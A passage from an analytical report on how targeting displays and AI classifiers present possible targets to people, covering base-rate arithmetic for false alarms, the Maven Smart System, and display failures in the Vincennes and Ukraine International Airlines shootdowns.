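# Interface Design for AI Classification and Decision Support in Military Targeting

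## How a possible target reaches a person on a screen

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, and with which weapon, in a way that serves the commander's purpose and stays within the law. Most people who do this work never see the object itself. They judge from a radar picture, a drone's video, a map covered in symbols or a list of candidates in order of priority. The software behind each display gathers reports from many sensors, combines those that seem to describe the same object, and sorts the objects into categories such as hostile, civilian or unknown. For decades, this software sorted objects by hand-written rules. Increasingly, it uses a learned classifier, a program that assigns categories based on patterns in its training examples.

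Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an interface as all the components of a system that give its user information or controls for a task. For example, a coloured box around a truck is information, and the button that sends an aircraft towards the truck is a control. A designer has to decide how many steps lie between them.

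### From detection to strike

Suppose a truck stops under trees beside a road in a country at war while a drone circles overhead. Different armed forces assign the steps to different people, but a headquarters that directs air strikes would handle the truck roughly as follows.

A drone's infrared camera shows a warm shape against cooler ground. This is a detection, and it establishes only that something is there. The sensor operator, who steers the camera, sees the shape on live video, and imagery analysts, often on another continent, watch the same video a moment later. Software then links successive detections into a track, a continuing record of one object's position, movement and eventually its identity. The track appears as a symbol on a shared map, and most people later in the process will see only this symbol, not the object itself. Someone has to watch the map for tracking errors,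 because the software can open two tracks for one truck or transfer the truck's track to a tractor that passes close by.

Classification means deciding what kind of object it is. A learned classifier may put a box around the shape and label it a truck or a rocket launcher, and an analyst at the video screen accepts or corrects the label. For identification, which establishes whose object it is, intelligence analysts at their own terminals compare its position with those of friendly units, look at where it came from and check for intercepted radio traffic from the spot. For an aircraft, an operator would also send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is poor evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken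 or switched off, and civilian aircraft carry no military codes.

If the truck now looks like an enemy launcher, a targeting officer nominates it by adding a file to a list. The file contains the coordinates, images, the reason for the attack, a suggested weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. The commander with authority to engage approves or rejects the nomination, usually from a summary and a map, perhaps with the drone's video on a wall display. A military lawyer advises. For targets that turn up at short notice, U.S. Air Force doctrine has the lawyer consider whether the data are sufficient and accurate enough for a positive identification, whether the attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, what precautions protect friendly troops, and whether the right authority has approved the strike. If the commander approves, an aircraft's crew receives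 the coordinates and finds the truck again on its own sensor display. After the strike, analysts review the video to judge the effect.

By now about eight people have looked at half a dozen displays. The commander, who carries the most responsibility, has usually seen the least raw evidence and depends on labels that others confirmed at other screens. On a warship under air attack, a few people around radar consoles in one room may go through the whole sequence in minutes, and the person who identifies the aircraft may sit within earshot of the person who approves the shot.

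The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, when there is time to add the target to the air tasking order (the plan that assigns aircraft to missions) or another plan, from dynamic targeting, when there is not. The Air Force cautions that the distinction depends on time, not on whether the target is fixed or mobile. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide dynamic targeting into find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment. A commander therefore tends to see a dynamic target as live video and a deliberate one as a file that someone may have compiled long before.

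NATO allies disagree about when a target must be identified. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy accepts positive identification during a mission only for dynamic targets, and places it in the fix step. This implies that a planned target should be positively identified before the aircraft takes off.

### What it is, whose it is, and whether anyone may attack it

What type of truck it is, whose it is and whether attacking it would be lawful are separate questions that depend on different evidence. Shape and heat are evidence of type. Allegiance has to be inferred from movements, radio traffic and the positions of one's own units. Where both sides use the same Soviet-designed launcher, as in Ukraine, even a perfect classification does not show which side it belongs to. Lawfulness depends on what the object is for, who is near it and what the attack would achieve.

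Displays tend to merge allegiance, type and lawfulness. The standard NATO and US map symbols show allegiance by the frame (a blue rectangle for a friendly unit, a red diamond for a hostile one, a green square for a neutral, a yellow four-lobed shape for an unknown) and type by the drawing inside it. No part of the basic symbol shows lawfulness, so people can easily read the red diamond as marking a lawful target. A list of categories such as "hostile, civilian, unknown" also mixes allegiance with legal status, since "hostile" concerns the first and "civilian" the second. An enemy army's ambulance is hostile in allegiance, but the law still protects it from attack.

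US military documents have given "positive identification" (PID) two different meanings, and an operator who ticks a box marked "PID" might mean either. Air-defence doctrine has defined it as an identification drawn from an object's observable characteristics, such as its appearance, its emissions or its reply to an IFF query, which covers type and allegiance. The rules-of-engagement card that US land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target, which also covers lawfulness.

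A label on an object cannot settle in advance whether an attack on it would be lawful, because that also depends on the circumstances of the attack. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack even a confirmed enemy launcher if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage, and the expected harm changes when a bus pulls in behind the launcher. Permission to attack is a separate matter from lawfulness. Headquarters keep no-strike lists of hospitals and similar places, but as one government noted in its reservations to the 2016 NATO doctrine, an entity may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always violate the law. A no-strike symbol may therefore mean that an attack would be illegal, or only that it needs more senior approval. A good display would show which of the two applies.

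Governments also disagree about how to treat possible targets whose status is in doubt. The later edition of NATO's doctrine presumes, in case of doubt, that an object that normally serves civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might require more certainty than combat allows. The US Department of Defense moved towards the NATO position in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to have commanders presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This dispute affects interface design because the software has to display unresolved objects somehow, and one allied officer could take "unknown" to mean "protected until shown otherwise" while another, looking at the same map, takes it to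 mean "not yet decided".

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The truck's path to the commander is an example of decision support, in which software gathers, sorts or recommends, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) takes this definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

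The same classifier could draw a box for an analyst or steer a missile. Puscas describes a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect a target and determine its type, then presents the result to an operator, who decides whether to engage. She writes that such a system is not autonomous as such, though some of its functions have a degree of autonomy. Some air-defence systems, including the US Patriot, can be set either to wait for the operator's command to fire or to fire unless the operator intervenes.

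Nadibaidze and colleagues think the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from decision support, which may matter more. They also distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role, and they see many cases where it appears to weaken it. Their concern has merit, since someone with ten seconds, one picture and a recommendation makes the decision in a largely formal sense. Still, a system that must wait for a person gives that person a chance to catch an error and gives a later inquiry someone to question. How useful that chance is depends on the display, the time available and the operator, so we learn little about the quality of the approval from knowing only that a human approves each strike.

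### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

When a person or machine sorts hostile objects from harmless ones, flagging a hostile object is a hit and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a harmless object is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection. A classifier usually gives each object a score and flags those that pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also turns some correct rejections into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better sensor or classifier.

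The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A ship's crew that expects missiles will tolerate many false alarms, at least as prompts to look again, but a headquarters that plans to bomb from the list should tolerate very few. An operator who sees only the flags that passed the threshold cannot tell which of these purposes the engineers set it for.

How far a flag deserves belief also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. Say that a classifier examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. That gives 19 hits, one miss and 49 false alarms. The analyst sees 68 flags, of which 19, or 28%, are right. So nearly three flags in four are wrong, and yet the manufacturer could truthfully call the classifier 95% accurate, because it sorts 950 of the 1,000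 objects correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

The 28% can also be calculated from odds. Before any flag, the odds that an object is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The classifier flags 95% of hostile objects and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. They become 19 to 49, which is a probability of 28%. The share of flags that are right is *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*), where *b* is the base rate, *H* is the share of hostile objects that the classifier catches, and *F* is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

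| Hostile among 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags (about) | Share of flags that are right | Hostile objects missed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% | 1 |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 26 | 62% | 4 |
| 200 | 95% | 5% | 230 | 83% | 10 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 52 | 4% | 0 |

The stricter threshold in the second row more than doubles the share of flags that are correct, but the classifier misses four hostile objects instead of one. For nine in ten flags to be correct without more missed targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. The last two rows keep the classifier's original settings and change only the location. Most flags are correct among an armoured force in open country, but nearly all are wrong in a town with two hostile vehicles, even though the box on the screen looks the same in both places.

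Usually, a person then checks the classifier's detections. Suppose the analyst also accepts 95% of the real targets and 5% of the false ones, and errs independently of the classifier. About 18 of the 19 hits and only two or three of the 49 false alarms would pass this check, so 88% of what goes forward would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, because an analyst who studies the same blurred image, with a box already drawn on it, will probably be misled by many of the same objects as the classifier. The real figure would then be lower, perhaps much lower.

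### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, puts most of these steps on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main builder is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, press reporting, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

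The platform first brings drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents together on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Analysts used to collect this data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that gathering it had taken 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has given only rough figures for how many older systems Maven has replaced. He said "about eight or nine" in March 2026, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying "six, eight, ten".

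Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite and drone video, and each one appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target, sees which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike it, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the effect through the surveillance feeds.

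This removes much of the copying between systems, and presumably some copying errors. But each handover also gave another person a chance to look. The demonstrations show what the software allows a user to do, and a unit's approval rules may well place several people between the box and the order. The ranking criteria that CSIS lists concern feasibility, which matters only after someone has determined whose side the possible target is on and whether attacking it would be lawful. The platform shows friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map, so evidence for answering those two questions may be close at hand.

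CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its figures support the claim about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, and US forces used the system in their 2026 strikes on Iran. The number of users reportedly passed 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS derived its figure of roughly 80,000 for 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. CSIS gives no comparable evidence for rigour, and reports neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. It describes validation of the labels as quick and straightforward, but quick validation is not obviously good validation if targets are rare and most boxes are wrong.

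Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denied in an October 2026 television interview that AI picks the targets (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). CSIS also describes a person selecting the target and ordering the strike. But software determines which objects get a yellow box, and can determine which strike option appears at the top.

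The companies that supply Maven's language models, which answer users' questions in words, have changed since CSIS wrote. CSIS names Anthropic's Claude, but also reports that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other vendors "months ago". His remarks, reported in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), indicate that Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. By early October the whole Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report.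 Sankar's list, as Stan reports it, also includes Google's models and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but he was speaking of the whole department, so the list does not show that Maven uses them. The yellow boxes come instead from the computer-vision models, whose production the Pentagon assigned to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2022.

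## Information the display leaves out

When Maven's software doesn't draw a yellow box around a truck, the truck is still in the video, but a busy analyst has little reason to look there. A display leaves out information whenever the person making a decision can't see a relevant fact at that moment. The cause may be the sensors, the software, the layout of the room or the limits of memory, and each calls for a different remedy.

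Some facts never enter the system. A radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, not who is on board, so redesigning the screen cannot add that information. Other facts are stored in the computer but appear on no screen. For example, a target list may hold the date of each record, but the commander's summary omits it. A fact may also appear on a screen the commander isn't watching, such as one a few feet away or one that has to be opened from a menu. Sometimes the operator has to work the fact out. If a console shows altitude only as a number, the operator has to remember the previous number and compare the two to tell whether the aircraft is climbing.

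All of these happened aboard the American cruiser Vincennes in 1988, within about seven minutes.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship shot it down with two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that the crew's testimony disagreed with the computer tapes from Aegis, the system that links the ship's radar to its computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own opinions.

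The radar detected the Airbus at 10:17 local time, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Bandar Abbas served both airliners and fighters, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything that took off from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. At 10:20 he announced an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and someone tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen. A minute later the officer who advised the captain on air threats told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show that he had heard.

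Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks. The crew had warned the aircraft several times on the military and civilian distress frequencies, and nobody had answered. About 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24. The Airbus was still climbing inside its assigned airway when the first missile struck it at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

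No display could have given Rogers some of the information he needed. The radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size, no American fighter was near enough to take a look, and a ship cannot know whether a pilot has heard a warning unless he replies or turns. But the display could have shown the airway's width. The large screen in front of the air-threat adviser showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide and the Airbus was a little over three miles from its centre. Rogers counted that distance as suspicious because the airliners he had seen before kept to the centreline. Crowe thought the point peripheral, since an attacker might choose to fly in an airway. Still, a shaded band 20 miles wide would have shown the aircraft inside the airway rather than off the line.

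### A military code from somewhere else

The Airbus's transponder sent one identity code for the whole flight, 6760 in Mode III, a mode that airliners use and military aircraft can also use. The identification supervisor announced a different code, 1100 in Mode II, which is a military mode. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

The investigators traced the error to a control called the range gate. When an IFF operator selects a track, the gate limits the equipment to replies from around that distance, which helps exclude other aircraft. On the Vincennes, the gate did not follow the selected track and stayed where it was until someone moved it by hand. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left the runway at Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At the speeds on the tapes, the Airbus would have flown about seven miles towards the ship in that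 time, while the gate stayed at the airfield. Any military aircraft parked there could then have sent the reply. Its signal would not normally have carried as far as the ship, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves along the surface and greatly extending their range. Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, so this is the most likely explanation but has not been established.

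The ship had two ways of showing IFF replies. The readout on the main consoles showed replies that the computer had matched to a track, and the only code it ever held for this track was 6760. The supervisor's separate indicator also showed replies that the computer had not matched to any track. The reply behind the "F-14" tag appeared there without its source, the one fact that would have exposed the error. The tag on the large screen did not show that the identification rested on a single unmatched reply that was not repeated. The petty officer who later reported the descent had queried the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode III, but his result did not change the tag.

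Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the selected track. That would prevent the error without relying on the operator to remember to move the gate.

### Climbing or descending

Rogers and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, each 42 inches square. These could show a track's identity, course, speed and position, but not its altitude. To see altitude, an officer had to look at a small text readout on his own console, which gave it as a number. The investigators' list of what the readout showed does not include rate of climb.

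The tapes show a steady ascent. Several operators remembered something else, as this selection from the U.S. Department of Defense record shows.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude that operators remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 (air tracker) |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 (combat systems coordinator) |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 (air controller) |
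| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 (air tracker) |

Some of these memories may date from after the missiles hit. Fogarty noticed that the air controller's figure of 7,800 feet at six miles matched the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after impact. Others who remembered 7,800 may also have been recalling the wreck's altitude. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the crew also heard reports of a descent before Rogers fired. Most of those reports came from the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who had queried the aircraft again. According to Crist, the coordinator's own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing.

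Fogarty offered two explanations. The first was "scenario fulfillment," in which the petty officer, having decided that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The second is more useful to a designer. He may have read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his readout. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, and at 12 miles the Airbus was at about 12,000 feet, so a listener could easily have taken "twelve, eleven, ten" for thousands of feet.

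Crist criticized the air-threat adviser for passing these reports to Rogers without checking them, and wrote that a quick look at the readout directly in front of him would have shown that the altitude was increasing. But one look would have shown only a number around 12,000, enough to refute a claim that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet but not a claim that it was descending. To check that, he had to look twice and subtract. The Airbus gained about 1,800 feet a minute on average, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. The subtraction is easy, but he also had to run a radio circuit and oversee the ship's air defence. Rogers's screen was set to the gunboats, and he said he did not normally use his readout but relied on operators who were better trained to read it.

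### The track number that changed

Another explanation for the descent involves the four-digit number that identifies each track. The Vincennes first gave the Airbus the number 4474. The frigate Sides, which shared its radar picture with the Vincennes over a data link, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis detected the duplicate, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. A few minutes later the British ship HMS Manchester used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

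Aegis had changed the Airbus's track number automatically, without alerting anyone. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that this misled the crew. On her account, which draws on interviews with Rogers, he asked what 4474 was doing as the Airbus neared 20 miles. An operator typed in that old number and read out the data for another aircraft, an American A-6 attack plane that was descending and accelerating.

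The tapes partly support this. At 10:22 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and saw an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the Airbus's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was flying at about 380. The investigators could not recover what Rogers and the officers beside him did at their own consoles, so someone there may have called up the old number too. But 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, before the petty officer began reporting a descent. The five-second reading also put the aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, which is hard to confuse with a contact 20 miles to the north. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared a number on the link during the period that mattered, and that no crossover had occurred.

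Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, compared the rival accounts and left the question open. She reports a passage that Rogers attributed to the Navy's medical team, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would distort the data in the same way. She also notes that Aegis did not record the ship's internal voice circuits, so there is no recording of what the petty officer said. The reused number may well have introduced one false reading, but it seems unlikely to account for a series of reports that continued until the ship fired its missiles. In either case, nothing on the display showed an operator who remembered 4474 that the number now referred to another aircraft.

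### Whether the omissions decided the outcome

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. In his endorsement, Crowe argued that the errors had not mattered much, but he still asked for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After visiting a mock-up of the system, he added that the captain should have some way to separate crucial information from the rest without shifting his attention between displays.

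Crowe considered the errors one at a time and argued that they were not critical. Without the F-14 label, he reasoned, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that an attacker can transmit a civilian code or none, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles still had room to dive and attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* describes the press briefing on the report, where Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and also said that the mistakes had not been critical.

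Others who signed the report were less sure. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers, and he called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Each error might have been too small to change the decision by itself, but Rogers received a military code, a descent and rising speed together, and the combination looked like an attack. At 20 miles he had waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm the threat, so contrary evidence had some influence on him. Even if the large screen had plainly shown "climbing", he would still have faced the gunboats, the unanswered warnings and the closing course, and nobody can know whether he would have waited another minute.

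The U.S. Department of Defense report does not support the account, sometimes given as a warning against distrusting machines, that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. An automatic rule in force that day could label tracks as assumed enemies, but only above 55,000 feet and at more than 1,150 knots. People assigned both of this track's labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14". Aegis held a climbing altitude and a Mode III code, which were consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, and no screen combined them. The case is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's good advice, because Aegis gave no advice.

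### The Navy's redesigned display

Two disasters prompted the Navy to study how its officers make such decisions. The frigate Stark held its fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft attacked it. A year later, the Vincennes fired on an airliner. A display that only made crews slower to shoot would have helped in the Vincennes case but made the Stark's problem worse. The research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), built a laboratory with six computer stations that imitated the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

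Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, report on ten pilot sessions, each with a different team. Each team worked through three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, in which aircraft of uncertain origin approached and did not answer warnings. Observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times, more than half of them in a single scenario. In 21 cases, a team did not act on information that one member had given another. In 15, a team was slow to detect or respond to an important contact. One team repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number in place of a declared hostile aircraft's, even when giving orders. This shows that trained crews do confuse track numbers under pressure, though it does not prove Dotterway's theory about the Vincennes.

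Much of the difficulty comes from the amount an officer has to remember. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that a full assessment of one contact draws on about twelve variables, and that two or three are rarely enough. For example, officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are warier of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between, as the Airbus did when the missiles hit it. In that range, the direction and rate of change are more informative than any single reading. An officer assessing five contacts has about sixty values to follow, many of them changing, and older systems left the user to remember the earlier ones. Users therefore had to rely most on short-term memory when they were under stress, which makes it worse.

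The prototype that came out of this work had six modules, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

| Module | What it shows | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, labelled and aligned, with the software's threat assessment | Hunting for values in a dense readout |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past movement, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own | Remembering earlier readings |
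| Response manager | Bars on a range scale, marking the earliest and latest point at which each planned action would be effective | Keeping a mental list of what to do next |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for a conclusion, evidence against it, and the assumptions it requires | Assembling the case from scattered reports |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured chips that mark each property as a fit, a misfit or unknown for a threat and for a non-threat | Recalling what typical aircraft do |
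| Track priority list and alerts | The contacts that most need attention, the next action for each and its past alerts | Noticing a new contact in a crowd |

A command display tells the user what to do, for example "engage", without giving reasons, while a status display shows the situation and leaves the conclusion to the user. The designers preferred status displays because an officer who receives a bare command has to work out the reasons for it before he can check it, and the consequences of a wrong shot are too severe to skip the check. The response manager combines the two by naming an action and showing the range that makes it timely. Officers who tried early versions insisted on access to the raw data before deciding to fire, so the prototype let them call it up for any contact.

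On the Vincennes, the track history would have shown the aircraft's climb as a rising line, so officers would not have had to subtract one altitude reading from another. The basis for assessment could have listed the climb, the Mode III replies and the absence of radar emissions as evidence against an attack, in the same place where officers looked for evidence of one. The prototype could not have corrected the false IFF code. In the laboratory, the simulator fed data directly into the prototype, but aboard ship the same supervisor might have entered the same code, and the comparison module would then have coloured it as consistent with a threat.

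*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a main experiment in which eight expert Navy teams ran simulated peacekeeping missions in coastal waters. The teams used their current system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. The published summary does not give the size of these differences.

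The drop in clarifying messages is the most persuasive result about omissions, because people ask each other questions when the screen lacks the information they need. On the Vincennes, the answers that came by voice were wrong. The defensive actions are harder to interpret. They can include a warning or a radar lock, and more of them is an improvement if the contact is a threat, but Rogers also believed he was defending his ship. A count of neutral aircraft wrongly engaged would be more relevant to his case, but it is not among the three reported results. In the pilot scenarios, the approaching aircraft flew away at the end, so there was no correct outcome against which to score a decision to fire.

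Only eight teams took part, and the prototype's designers ran the test. The teams received all six modules at once, so the results cannot show whether the history graph or the alerts accounted for most of the effect. After the pilot sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski planned to fill the four supporting positions with trained confederates, because real support teams varied so much that they obscured the performance of the two senior officers. This was sensible experimental practice, but if the later study followed the plan, it held constant the part of the crew where the Vincennes's errors began. In *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) described the same experiment and added that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them.

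### When the screen shows everything

Adding the omitted information quickly overcrowds the display. Hutchins and Kowalski put the normal background traffic in the Persian Gulf at 120 to 180 contacts at one time. A screen showing all twelve variables for 150 contacts would hold 1,800 values, nearly all of them about merchant ships and airliners that nobody needs to think about. The captain would miss the altitude of the one important aircraft even though it was on the screen.

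There is little direct evidence that clutter causes errors. Observers in the pilot sessions classed seven of the 148 errors as a failure to clear clutter from the display, and the sessions did not compare a crowded screen with a sparse one. Clutter may also have contributed to errors in other classes, such as slow detection.

The Vincennes provides an audio example. The ship reserved one internal voice circuit for the officers who coordinated its defence, but operators at many other stations had joined it. The circuit was so busy that people struggled to pass on information, and its quality deteriorated until the crew had to switch between it and another. The petty officer who believed that the aircraft was descending told investigators that he took "every open spot" to repeat his reports, so that nobody would forget about it. On a crowded channel, the message repeated most often is the most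 likely to get through, even if it is wrong. As far as the record shows, Rogers was told once that the contact might be a commercial flight.

Designers can reduce clutter by filtering, which deliberately leaves out information. In 1993 Hutchins and Kowalski planned a display that would show only tracks that might prove important. The later prototype ranked contacts by priority and kept the raw data a click away. This is safer because an officer can recover information that was ranked low, although he still has to suspect that it is there. Small additions can also help considerably. An up or down arrow beside the selected track takes up the space of one character and would have met Crowe's most specific request.

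A filter can also remove the context that makes a contact look ordinary. Almost any filter for possible threats would have kept Flight 655 on the screen, since it came from an Iranian military airfield and flew straight at the ship. The same filter would have removed the airliners that had flown that route on other days at similar speeds and with similar codes, leaving an officer with one suspicious aircraft and nothing to compare it with.

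## Information the display gets wrong or states too firmly

A display is misleading when a reader who knows the symbols and reads them correctly comes away with a false belief. This differs from misreading, where the screen is right and the person is wrong, as when the petty officer on the Vincennes reported a descent that his readout would have contradicted. It also differs from omission, which leaves the reader without a fact but not necessarily with a false belief. An officer who notices that an aircraft's altitude is missing can ask someone for it, but has no reason to ask if the screen shows the wrong altitude.

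In practice, a display can mislead by omission. If a console doesn't show a fault in the IFF equipment, its operator misjudges every friendly aircraft whose reply fails to appear.

A display can mislead in at least three ways. It can show a wrong value that looks as reliable as a correct one. It can use the same symbol whether a category fits the evidence closely or barely. It can also fail to show that an input has failed. Official inquiries have examined a shooting involving each problem.

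### A radar turned by 107 degrees

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The crew operated a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (The Ukrainian Week, 2020) describes an Iranian civil aviation report, which says the crew had moved the vehicle that morning without recalibrating it. As a result, every direction on its display was wrong by 107 degrees.

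A vehicle-mounted radar measures direction relative to the vehicle. To place an object on a map, the software also needs the direction the vehicle faces, and if that setting is wrong, the whole picture rotates around the vehicle. The display still shows correctly how far away the object is, its speed and altitude, and whether it is coming closer, but its position and heading are wrong. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft 20 km away would appear about 32 km from its true position, and its heading would also be off by 107 degrees.

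Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the Iranian map gives the airliner's false direction as 56°, while the text of the report gives 52°. If the map's figure is the direction of flight, subtracting the error gives 309°, or northwest, a natural heading from Tehran to Kyiv. An airliner leaving for Ukraine therefore appeared to be flying northeast. The Daily Beast's *Iran blames misaligned radar for Ukrainian flight crash* reports the finding that the operator took it for another, unidentified aircraft.

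Only a comparison with something outside the vehicle, such as another radar's track or the known position of the airport, could have exposed the error, because all the tracks had rotated together on the screen and were still consistent with one another. The crew fired without seeking authorisation, so they never had a conversation in which someone might have made that comparison.

All this is Iran's account of its own forces, published after the government had spent days blaming a technical fault in the aircraft. In its final report, Iran again blamed the radar and the operator, and Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) quotes the objection that the report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions". The misalignment account is geometrically consistent, but that doesn't establish that the misalignment was decisive. The account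 is also convenient for everyone above the crew because it directs blame away from them.

### The Tornado that matched the rules for a missile

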